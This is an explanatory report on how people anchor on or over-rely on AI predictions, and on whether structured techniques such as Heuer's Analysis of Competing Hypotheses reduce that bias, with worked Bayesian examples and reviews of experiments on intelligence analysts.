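# Do structured analytic techniques reduce anchoring on AI predictions?

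## Anchoring on model outputs: what it is and when it is an error

In many organisations, a model scores a case and a person makes the final decision. A bank's fraud analyst sees a risk score at the top of an invoice file, and a pathologist estimates the share of tumour cells in a slide with a software estimate beside it. The person is there to catch the model's mistakes, but their judgment tends to shift towards the output even when it is wrong, which makes the check less useful. Intelligence analysts have long used structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for setting out hypotheses, evidence or assumptions step by step, to guard against similar errors in purely human work. Whether these techniques also help someone who reviews a model's output depends first on what counts as an error.

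Psychologists call the influence of an early value on later judgments anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the share. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) reports that people who saw 10 estimated 25% and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel carried no information about the share, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error. Most anchors in working life do carry some information, so anchoring in the strict sense is only the influence of an early value or answer beyond what is justified by the evidence it provides.

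Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. A fraud analyst who distrusts a supplier may accept a high risk score at once but look for flaws in a low one, so this bias can move her judgement away from the model's score as easily as towards it.

Automation bias is the acceptance of a machine's output without checking it oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the user acts on wrong guidance. An analyst who approves every unflagged invoice risks an error of omission even though no number has influenced her estimate. The counterpart of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that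 the machine is more reliable. Kahn et al. cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Overreliance and underreliance are names for outcomes, whatever went on in the person's head. Overreliance is following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that sorts the cases in which a person's first judgment and the model's advice conflict:

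| | Person keeps the first judgment | Person switches to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | correct self-reliance | overreliance |
| Person wrong, model right | underreliance | correct reliance on the model |

When a person's first judgment matches the model's advice, their final answer does not show whether they relied on the model, because they would give the same answer whether they ignored it or copied it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whereas the table counts only people who abandoned a correct answer. Two experiments can report different rates of overreliance just because they define it differently.

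### Weight of advice

For numerical judgments researchers often use a finer measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the fraud analyst first puts the risk at 30, the model's score is 70, and she settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. If the advice matches the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists with an AI aid, excluded such cases and found a mean weight of 0.51 in the rest.

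The formula also requires a first estimate. A reviewer who sees the score on opening the file never forms one, so an experimenter has to compare groups instead, such as people who saw a high score and people who saw a low one.

*Stuck on Suggestions* treats its figure as a sign of moderate anchoring, but under the strict definition the figure alone is not enough to show that. The analyst moved too little if the true risk in her case was 70, but if it was 30, the model's prediction made her estimate less accurate. Over many cases, the best weight to give the model depends on how accurate it is compared with the person. That weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

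### When following the model is right

Collins and others have objected that a model's output is evidence, unlike the arbitrary number on a rigged wheel, and that a person who moves towards good evidence is reasoning well.

A small calculation shows how far a reviewer should move. After reading a file, a reviewer gives hypothesis X a probability of 40%. A model outputs X in 80% of the cases where X is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false, and in this case it outputs X. Assume that the model's errors are independent of the reviewer's evidence, so that among true cases, and likewise among false ones, the model is no likelier to fail on the files that mislead the reviewer. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the reviewer multiplies the odds held so far by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the output occurs when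 X is true than when it is false:

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 2.67, which is a probability of about 73%.

Rationally, a reviewer who leaned against X should now lean towards it because of the model's output. But the size of the shift depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the model and the reviewer both drew on the same misleading document, the output partly repeats evidence the reviewer has already counted, and the right answer is below 73%. If the output only restates the reviewer's own evidence, the figure should stay at 40%.

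Where bias enters can be put in the same terms. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, wrote it into Bayes' rule as a set of exponents, under the same assumption of independence:

final odds = (ratio for the case evidence)ᵅ × (ratio for the model's output)ᵝ × (prior odds)ᵞ

A rational reviewer has every exponent at 1. In their model, anchoring on the machine means β is above 1, so the output counts for more than it should, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1. If the prior is the 40%, which already accounts for the file, an unbiased reviewer ends at 73%. With β at 2, the likelihood ratio grows from 4 to 16 and the reviewer ends at 91%. With γ at 2, the reviewer ends at 64%. All three reviewers end above 50% and would now answer "X", so an experimenter who records only whether people switched to the machine's answer cannot tell them apart.

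Collins objects to two experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time to decide reduces anchoring. One of his complaints is that they told participants the AI was 85% accurate when, in the second experiment, its accuracy on the main task was around 60%. The reviewer at 40% should move to 79% if the model is right 85% of the time on true and false cases alike, but only to 50% if it is right 60% of the time. A participant who goes to 79% has used the stated figure correctly and still ends up too high. It seems fair to call that overreliance, since it reduces accuracy, but the error comes from what the participant was told about the model, so a procedure for weighing evidence more carefully would not correct it.

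He goes further and argues that people more often give models too little weight than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of human and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is weaker support than it seems, because a team can do worse than the AI either by rejecting its output too often or by rejecting it about as often as it should but on the wrong occasions.

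Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two failures. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. They object to this definition because no reviewer knows at the time whether the recommendation is correct. Among cases where the person and the AI disagree, they define the reliance level as the share in which the person follows the AI, and the appropriate level as the share in which an ideal Bayesian with the same information would do so. They divide the lost payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

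Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments and found that the explanation for poor performance changes when losses from following the AI too often or too rarely are separated from losses from failing to distinguish when to follow it. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. The original paper suggested that explanations had not helped because people relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from failing to distinguish when to follow it. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have produced better results than they achieved in any condition. An experiment of that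 kind can hardly show any benefit from human review, whatever technique the reviewers use.

A technique can reduce overreliance on a model and still increase total errors, which matters when testing such techniques. Suppose a reviewer gives X a 40% chance in each of 1,000 files like the one above, and X is true in 400 and false in 600. The model outputs X in 320 of the true cases and 120 of the false ones. A reviewer who always follows the model makes 200 errors: the 120 false cases and the 80 true cases it missed. A reviewer who ignores it and always answers "not X" makes 400. If a checklist leads reviewers to accept only half of the 440 outputs of X, without helping them tell which are correct, overreliance falls from 120 cases to 60. But the reviewers also reject 160 correct outputs, so total errors rise from 200 to 300.

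This checklist would look like a success in an experiment that included only the model's mistakes. A fair test therefore needs cases where the model is right as well as cases where it is wrong, and must report results for both. In Collins's reading of the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, every condition that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

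*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, reports both errors. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time, which looks more like confirmation bias than deference to machines. When the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

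### Human review in law and in military experiments

Lawmakers rely on human review to guard against harm from AI, and the European Union's AI Act addresses the risk that reviewers will over-rely on AI output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, says providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of this possible tendency, called "automation bias". Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These duties do not apply yet. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses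 in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on the bias itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they warn that providers may settle for a notice in the manual or push overseers into discounting good outputs. They also doubt that a breach would be easy to prove, because a single decision rarely shows bias, and calling a decision biased requires knowing the correct outcome, which is often disputed in matters such as fair hiring.

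Experimenters can fix the correct outcome in advance, as two related survey experiments did for a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few visible features. After a first answer, respondents usually received a recommendation, randomly correct or incorrect, from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then switch. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% as background rose, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know a little about AI. But the measure counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so the curve doesn't show how often people should have deferred.

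The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues did separate right advice from wrong. In May 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample, surveyed in 2022, who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. But cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%.

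Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so may selection into West Point or the three years between the surveys. The public sample also got only 52% of practice rounds right, compared with 77% for the cadets. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who performs at that level has good reason to defer to an algorithm that the survey describes as extensively tested.

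The figures for rejected advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Yet they count 1,592 trials, while 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 1,560 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. If their total includes trials in which the person and the algorithm agreed, some people recorded as rejecting correct advice had already given the correct answer.

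## How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works and where a model's output enters it

Someone who finds a model's prediction at the top of a file already has an answer to test the evidence against. Intelligence analysts often start with an answer even without a model. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available information supports it, and look no further if it does. But much of that information may fit other answers just as well. Heuer's remedy, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), has the analyst rate how consistent each item of evidence is with every plausible hypothesis, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

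Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for analysts working on particularly difficult problems, and in the 1980s it was the core of a course on Soviet deception for several agencies. He later described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) calls ACH perhaps the best known of the structured techniques. By then, American agencies were teaching these techniques in introductory classes and training manuals.

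In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the method (ACH) a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but the chapter's notes cite no experiment on it, and he concedes that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) recommends ACH for controversial issues where analysts need a clear record of their reasoning. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) says that the basic techniques it teaches, combined with critical thinking, are the "best first line of defense" against common biases. But RAND, a research organisation that reviewed a sample of intelligence reports, found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether structured techniques improved their analysis.

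### The eight steps in an invented case

Suppose a fraud analyst has to explain why a supplier's bills doubled in one quarter. Heuer's first step is to list the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. She settles on three: fraud (the supplier is billing for goods it never delivered), error (faulty software is billing each delivery twice) and growth (her company is buying more).

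Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis at this stage just because nothing supports it yet. He gives the example of India's 1998 nuclear test. American intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon, but a government hiding its preparations would have left few signs, so their absence was only weak evidence against an upcoming test. Heuer sets no correct number of hypotheses but thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.

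In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. For each hypothesis, she asks what she would expect to see if it were true. For example, growth should bring more deliveries, so she checks the warehouse records.

In the third step, the analyst draws up a matrix and works across the rows, rating each item of evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.

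| Evidence | Fraud | Error | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bills doubled | C | C | C |
| 2. Deliveries did not rise | C | C | I |
| 3. Every extra invoice is just below the sum that needs a second signature | C | C | I |
| 4. The supplier opened its books as soon as she asked | I | C | C |
| 5. The extra invoices carry new numbers | C | I | C |

In the fourth step, the analyst reconsiders the hypotheses and strikes out evidence that does not help to choose between them. Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one hypothesis than another. Heuer illustrates this with a made-up matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements fit every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were more likely if Iraq was planning to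 retaliate. In the supplier's case, the analyst strikes out item 1 because it fits all three explanations.

In the fifth step, she works down the columns and counts the inconsistencies. Growth has two, while fraud and error have one each. Heuer counts evidence against a hypothesis because an analyst can easily compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any hypothesis. He treats the count as only a rough ranking, since some items matter more than others, and insists that the analyst make the decision herself.

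If an analyst disagrees with the matrix, Heuer says she has left out something that influences her thinking and should add it. This is good advice when she has forgotten a piece of evidence, but it can also let an earlier belief influence the analysis again. An analyst who had seen a high fraud score, and felt that a tie between fraud and error must be wrong, could keep adding rows until fraud came out ahead.

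The sixth step tests how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. The only evidence against fraud is that the supplier opened its books. If the supplier had falsified them for such a visit, nothing would be inconsistent with fraud and it would become the leading hypothesis, so she compares the books with bank records before going further.

The analyst then reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, including those she thinks less probable. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, which leaves the reader to guess how likely the alternatives are.

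The last step is to name future events that would change the conclusion. If the company lowers the threshold for requiring a second signature and the extra invoices shrink to stay below it, fraud becomes much more likely. If the supplier repairs its software and the bills return to normal, error becomes much more likely. Naming these events in advance makes them harder to explain away.

### What the count loses

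Item 3 is consistent with both fraud and error, so both cells contain a C and the item doesn't affect how their counts compare. But a cheating supplier has a reason to keep invoices below the limit, whereas duplicated invoices would all fall below it only if the originals happened to. The analyst might expect this pattern in 60% of frauds and 20% of errors, which would make it three times as probable under fraud.

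Heuer allows analysts to replace the letters with such probabilities. The question for each cell is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true:

| Evidence | Fraud | Error | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. No rise in deliveries | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 3. Invoices just below the limit | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 4. Books opened at once | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 5. New invoice numbers | 80% | 20% | 80% |

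If the three hypotheses start equally likely and the items are independent under each hypothesis, she can multiply down each column and compare the results. Fraud comes to 0.0864, error to 0.0288 and growth to 0.0032, or 73%, 24% and 3% of the total. Items 4 and 5 cancel out between fraud and error, so the whole difference between those two comes from item 3, which the count left out.

Even the row she struck out may have held some information. If the total was almost exactly twice the usual sum, that would be much more likely with software that bills every delivery twice than with fraud. When a row has three Cs, it is worth checking whether the evidence is more likely under some hypotheses than others before deleting the row.

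The National Research Council raises a similar objection. Recalling diplomats could be consistent both with planning hostilities and with trying to prevent them, and an analyst may miss this ambiguity unless she assesses the probabilities explicitly. The Council also objects that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. If past overbilling at the company was due to error six times as often as to fraud, error is still twice as likely as fraud after counting the evidence, which favours fraud by 3 to 1. The analyst could add the company's history as another row, since Heuer counts background assumptions as evidence, but a single "inconsistent" rating cannot express odds of six to one.

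The council adds that including many unlikely hypotheses in a matrix can make the favoured one look better than it should. This risk matters more when a language model can supply a dozen unlikely hypotheses in seconds.

### Where to put the model's prediction

Now suppose the company also has a model that flags suspicious suppliers, and it has flagged this one. The analyst could enter the flag as a row of evidence, ask a model to suggest hypotheses, or wait to look at the flag until she has finished her analysis.

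If she enters the flag as a row, it is one item of evidence among several, and she has to ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis. A model that looks for unusual invoices will often flag billing errors too, so she would be wrong to rate the flag as consistent only with fraud. If the model flags 80% of frauds, 60% of errors and 5% of suppliers whose sales have grown, the flag is strong evidence against growth but hardly helps to separate fraud from error. In Heuer's sixth step, she can remove the row and see whether her conclusion changes.

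A separate row limits how much weight she openly gives the flag, but the flag can still anchor her ratings of the other evidence. If she saw it before rating the supplier's open books, she might decide that a clever fraudster would also open the books, and rate them C under fraud instead of I. Deleting the model's row later would not change that rating.

A model could help by suggesting hypotheses, since Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, but it may also anchor the analyst on its list. Suppose the model proposes fraud and growth but misses the software fault, so the matrix has no column for error. Fraud then has one inconsistency and growth has two, so fraud wins outright. Item 5, the main evidence against error, now fits both remaining hypotheses, so the analyst strikes it out. She has followed every step, and nothing in the matrix shows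 that an explanation is missing.

In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes candidate explanations for events such as epidemics and cyberattacks. He acknowledges that this stage, and the library of causes it draws on, limit what the analysis can contain. A long list of hypotheses creates a different problem. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) warns that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. An analyst who receives twenty must discard most before she can fill in a matrix, and she may drop the ones that sound least convincing even though nothing has disproved them. Listing her own hypotheses first, and using the model only to add to them, would at least prevent her from missing a hypothesis she would have thought of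 just because the model left it out.

If the analyst waits to look at the flag until she has completed the matrix, it cannot affect her hypotheses or ratings. She also has the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. This gives the most protection against anchoring on the model, but it requires a full analysis of every file, including the many where the model is right. She must still decide how much to revise her judgment after seeing the flag, and the right amount depends on whether the model used anything she had not already considered.

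### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an analyst thinks a hypothesis and its opposite are equally likely. She then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

A model given only the same report predicts that the hypothesis is true. If she enters the prediction as a second row with the same likelihood ratio, her odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But the prediction only restates the report, so her probability should still be 80%. A colleague's memo that relied on the model could enter as a third row and raise it to 98%, even though all three rows rest on the same report.

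The correct ratio for the model's row is:

probability of the prediction, given the hypothesis and the evidence already in the matrix / probability of the prediction, given the opposite and the same evidence

If the model works only from the report, its prediction for that report will be the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. The ratio is therefore 1, and the prediction's row in the matrix should not change the analyst's judgment. The model's overall accuracy can't show whether its prediction is additional evidence, because a model can be right most of the time and still add nothing to a report the analyst has read.

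The same mistake can decide the supplier's case if inconsistencies are simply counted. Suppose the model was given only the invoices and flagged the supplier because the extra ones had new numbers and were just below the limit. Both facts are already in the matrix. If she adds the flag as consistent with fraud and inconsistent with error and growth, fraud still has one inconsistency but error now has two, so the flag breaks the tie without adding new evidence.

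Here the output moves the analyst further than the evidence justifies, though she may have had no wish to believe it. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, objects that Heuer and Randolph Pherson, his later co-author on a book about structured techniques, attribute failures of analysis to emotion and psychological bias and leave out errors of logic. Double counting is one such error, and rating each row carefully and separately will not reveal it.

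Intelligence agencies knew about a version of this problem before they used language models. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns analysts about circular reporting, in which one original source comes back through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. Analysts usually guard against this by tracing each report to its origin. With a model, that means finding out what it read and combining rows that rest on the same material. The analyst could also run the model again without the shared report. If the model no longer makes the prediction, the report was probably its basis. If the prediction remains, the prediction's row may deserve some weight, though often less than the model's record alone would suggest.

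The analyst's check on the prediction is even less independent when the model fills in the matrix. Suppose she and the model each misread 10% of files, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will misread the same file only 1% of the time, so her reading will usually expose the model's mistake. If she instead accepts the cells the model fills in, the same misreading can produce both a wrong prediction and a matrix that appears to confirm it, in up to 10% of files.

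She can check the cells, but all fifteen in the supplier's case are already filled in, so she now has fifteen small anchors instead of one. A matrix full of plausible ratings may also look more trustworthy than a bare score.

### AI in intelligence work in 2026

CIA analysts already work with some of these arrangements, or soon will. UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a Washington speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The blog also reports that one of them produced an intelligence report entirely by machine. Keenan, in *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, says only that AI assisted with at least one product. Both sources are blog posts, and Keenan's credits AI in its byline, so neither is strong evidence of how much people contributed.

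Keenan also reports that the CIA will build AI assistants into its analytic platforms to help draft judgments, test conclusions, sort data by priority and flag trends for human review. These tasks enter Heuer's procedure at different points. A drafted judgment gives the analyst a conclusion before she has set out any alternatives, which ACH was meant to prevent. Pfaff warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may overweight them. Using a model to test a conclusion she has already reached comes closer to withholding its output until the end. Flagging trends could help with the eighth step, provided she chose the signs herself.

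The influence of sorting data is easier to overlook because the model gives no opinion on the answer, but sorting affects which items reach the second step, and an analyst cannot rate evidence she never sees. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as work in which decision-makers delegate their senses and sense-making to an intelligence service. On that description, sorting delegates part of the sensing to a model, and drafting delegates part of the sense-making. If one model does both, its draft will rest on evidence it selected.

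Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* reports that the agency speaks of AI "coworkers" and "teams of AI agents". Agents that share a model or a set of documents may repeat one another's mistakes, so five agreeing agents could deserve little more weight than one. Pareschi warns that in mixed groups of people and AI agents, the first agent to reach a confident conclusion can pull the rest towards it, even without sufficient evidence.

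AI could also improve the record of how analysts reached a judgment. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered usually do not accompany the finished report, and argues that AI tools can now carry out and record each step. ACH was partly intended to leave such a record. But if software fills in the matrix, a complete log would show that every cell has a rating, but not that a person had thought about any of the ratings.

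Some of the intended readers may not wait for an analyst's matrix. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* describes platforms, such as OSIRIS, through which policymakers are beginning to work with intelligence directly, and argues that this makes trusted judgment and validation more valuable. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should run at the same time. It would be hard to withhold a model's output until the end of an analysis in such a system, because the analysis might have no clear end. Time pressure also makes withholding the output harder. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely shows up as an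 immediate error.

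## Experiments on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

Hardly anyone had tested ACH when Heuer called it proven in 1999. Robert Folker compared it with less formal approaches in a paper published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown et al., 2004) calls his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. It adds that nobody had yet directly tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, which was Heuer's main aim in designing it.

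They ran that test at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. Lehner and others from the same team published it again in a journal in 2008.

### The battleship experiment

In April 1989 an explosion wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa, and nobody has conclusively established the cause. Participants in the MITRE study weighed three explanations: a crew member rammed the powder bags into the gun too hard or too far, friction produced a static spark, or the gun captain hid an incendiary device among the bags.

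The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and 12 of them had been intelligence analysts for a median of 9.5 years. They received 60 items of evidence by email, in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations. Twelve of the 24, chosen at random, first worked through an ACH tutorial. As they read, they filled in a matrix, rating how well each item fit each explanation from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). The other 12 read the evidence without a matrix and filled one in only at the end.

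The researchers arranged the evidence so that early impressions would mislead. The first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage and contained nothing against any explanation. Evidence in the later rounds counted mainly against those two. By the end, the evidence for friction outweighed the evidence against it by 5.5 to 1 on the researchers' ratings, compared with roughly 2.5 to 1 for the others.

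Neither group ended with friction in first place. With ACH, friction's average rose from 22.9 points after the first round to 31.6 after the last, and without ACH it fell from 30.2 to 28.5. Heuer would have predicted a difference in that direction, but participants' ratings varied so much that chance could easily have produced it. One participant took 42 points away from friction between the first round and the last, and another added 40. Cheikes and colleagues found no evidence that ACH reduced anchoring, but they call this result weak. Participants often disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence was, so some who stuck with ramming may have been responding sensibly to the evidence as they saw it.

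The results on confirmation bias were clearer. The researchers compared each person's confidence in an explanation after one round with how they rated the next round's evidence for it. People gave higher ratings to evidence for explanations they already favoured. They almost never misread contrary evidence as support. Of 984 ratings of evidence that bore on an explanation, only 14 went in the opposite direction from the researchers' own. Participants usually agreed on whether an item supported an explanation, but they gave evidence for their favourite a +2 and comparable evidence for another explanation a +1 or 0. A 1989 study of army intelligence analysts by Tolcott and colleagues had already found much the same with 45 reports on where an enemy would attack.

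The correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it. That difference was not statistically significant. A large difference appeared only when the researchers separated the former analysts from everyone else:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Professional analysis experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
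| No such experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

On these figures, ACH removed most of the bias in people without experience but did not reduce it in professionals. This result is fragile because it depends on the figure of 0.77, which comes from five people. The significance test treated their 45 pairs of ratings (nine each) as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The comparison was also an afterthought, since the team had not chosen participants for their experience.

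The timing of the ratings is also a problem. People without a matrix rated the evidence only after reading all of it, so their ratings may have reflected the conclusion they had reached by then. Cheikes and colleagues checked for this and found that people seemed to settle on a rating when they first read an item. But they checked only the experienced participants, and the benefit of ACH appeared only in the others.

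ACH also affected how participants misread items that the researchers considered neutral. Without ACH, 61 of 78 misreadings saw support for the explanation being assessed rather than contradiction, compared with 53 of 101 with ACH. But participants leaned towards seeing support about as often for explanations they doubted as for the one they preferred, so ACH corrected a general tendency to see support here rather than confirmation bias.

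### ACH in the hands of British analysts

A later British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence agencies. Its scenario drew on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, and its two hypotheses were equally likely at the start. ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias, or to how much that bias affected their analysis. It also didn't change how many were swayed by the order in which the evidence arrived. The possibility of deception influenced how credible participants found a piece of information more than anything else did.

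The experiment was small, with about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect, 45% for a medium one and 23% for a small one. It is therefore reasonable evidence against a large benefit from ACH, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

None of this shows whether people in the ACH groups followed Heuer's method. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined that with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A random half took a half-day ACH course before the experiment, and the rest took it afterwards. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 items of evidence, such as his language, and knew each tribe's share of the population. They wrote down their reasoning, and the researchers coded it.

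| What the analyst did | ACH group (25) | Untrained group (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all four hypotheses | 23 | 25 |
| Took account of which evidence was diagnostic | 20 | 8 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 | 13 |

The training led analysts to pay more attention to diagnostic evidence and question their assumptions far more often. They also largely ignored how common each tribe was, a weakness of ACH that the National Research Council had pointed out.

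But most of the trained analysts did not follow Heuer's central rule, which is to choose a hypothesis by counting the evidence against it. Only 5 of the 25 did so, while 19 counted the evidence for and against, and one counted only the evidence for. Among the 20 untrained analysts whose method the researchers could identify, 16 counted both kinds and 4 counted only the evidence for. The training could not have reduced this kind of confirmation bias much, because so few untrained analysts showed it.

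Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The researchers could follow the reasoning of 16 untrained analysts, and all 16 reached the conclusion their reasoning implied. Trained analysts also scored the evidence less consistently. Only one of the 25 applied the same scoring rule to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency the researchers could judge. About a third of each group picked the right tribe.

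A manager cannot assume that an analyst's conclusion came from the completed ACH matrix. The analyst may have believed the conclusion before starting, found that the matrix favored a different one, and kept the original anyway.

### Hypotheses in rows or in columns

In the 2019 experiment, 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix like Heuer's, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, without being told to.

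Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested whether Heuer's matrix layout helps. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university a problem with two hypotheses, A and B, and 12 items of evidence. The researchers had marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would pick A, and anyone who counted contrary evidence, with or without the supporting evidence, would pick B. One group saw Heuer's layout, another saw the same matrix turned on its side, and a third read a paragraph of text about each hypothesis.

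| Layout | Picked A (counted only support) |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns, as in ACH | 34 of 55 (62%) |
| Hypotheses in rows | 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Text | 37 of 55 (67%) |

Turning the matrix so that hypotheses were in rows reduced the bias, while Heuer's layout did little better than plain text, and the differences between the three groups were statistically significant. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to read across than down. With hypotheses in rows, a reader can see all the evidence for and against one hypothesis before moving to the next. In Heuer's layout, the reader has to keep a running total for every hypothesis at once. When the evidence became less credible, about three quarters of people in every group changed their answer, so the layout made no difference there.

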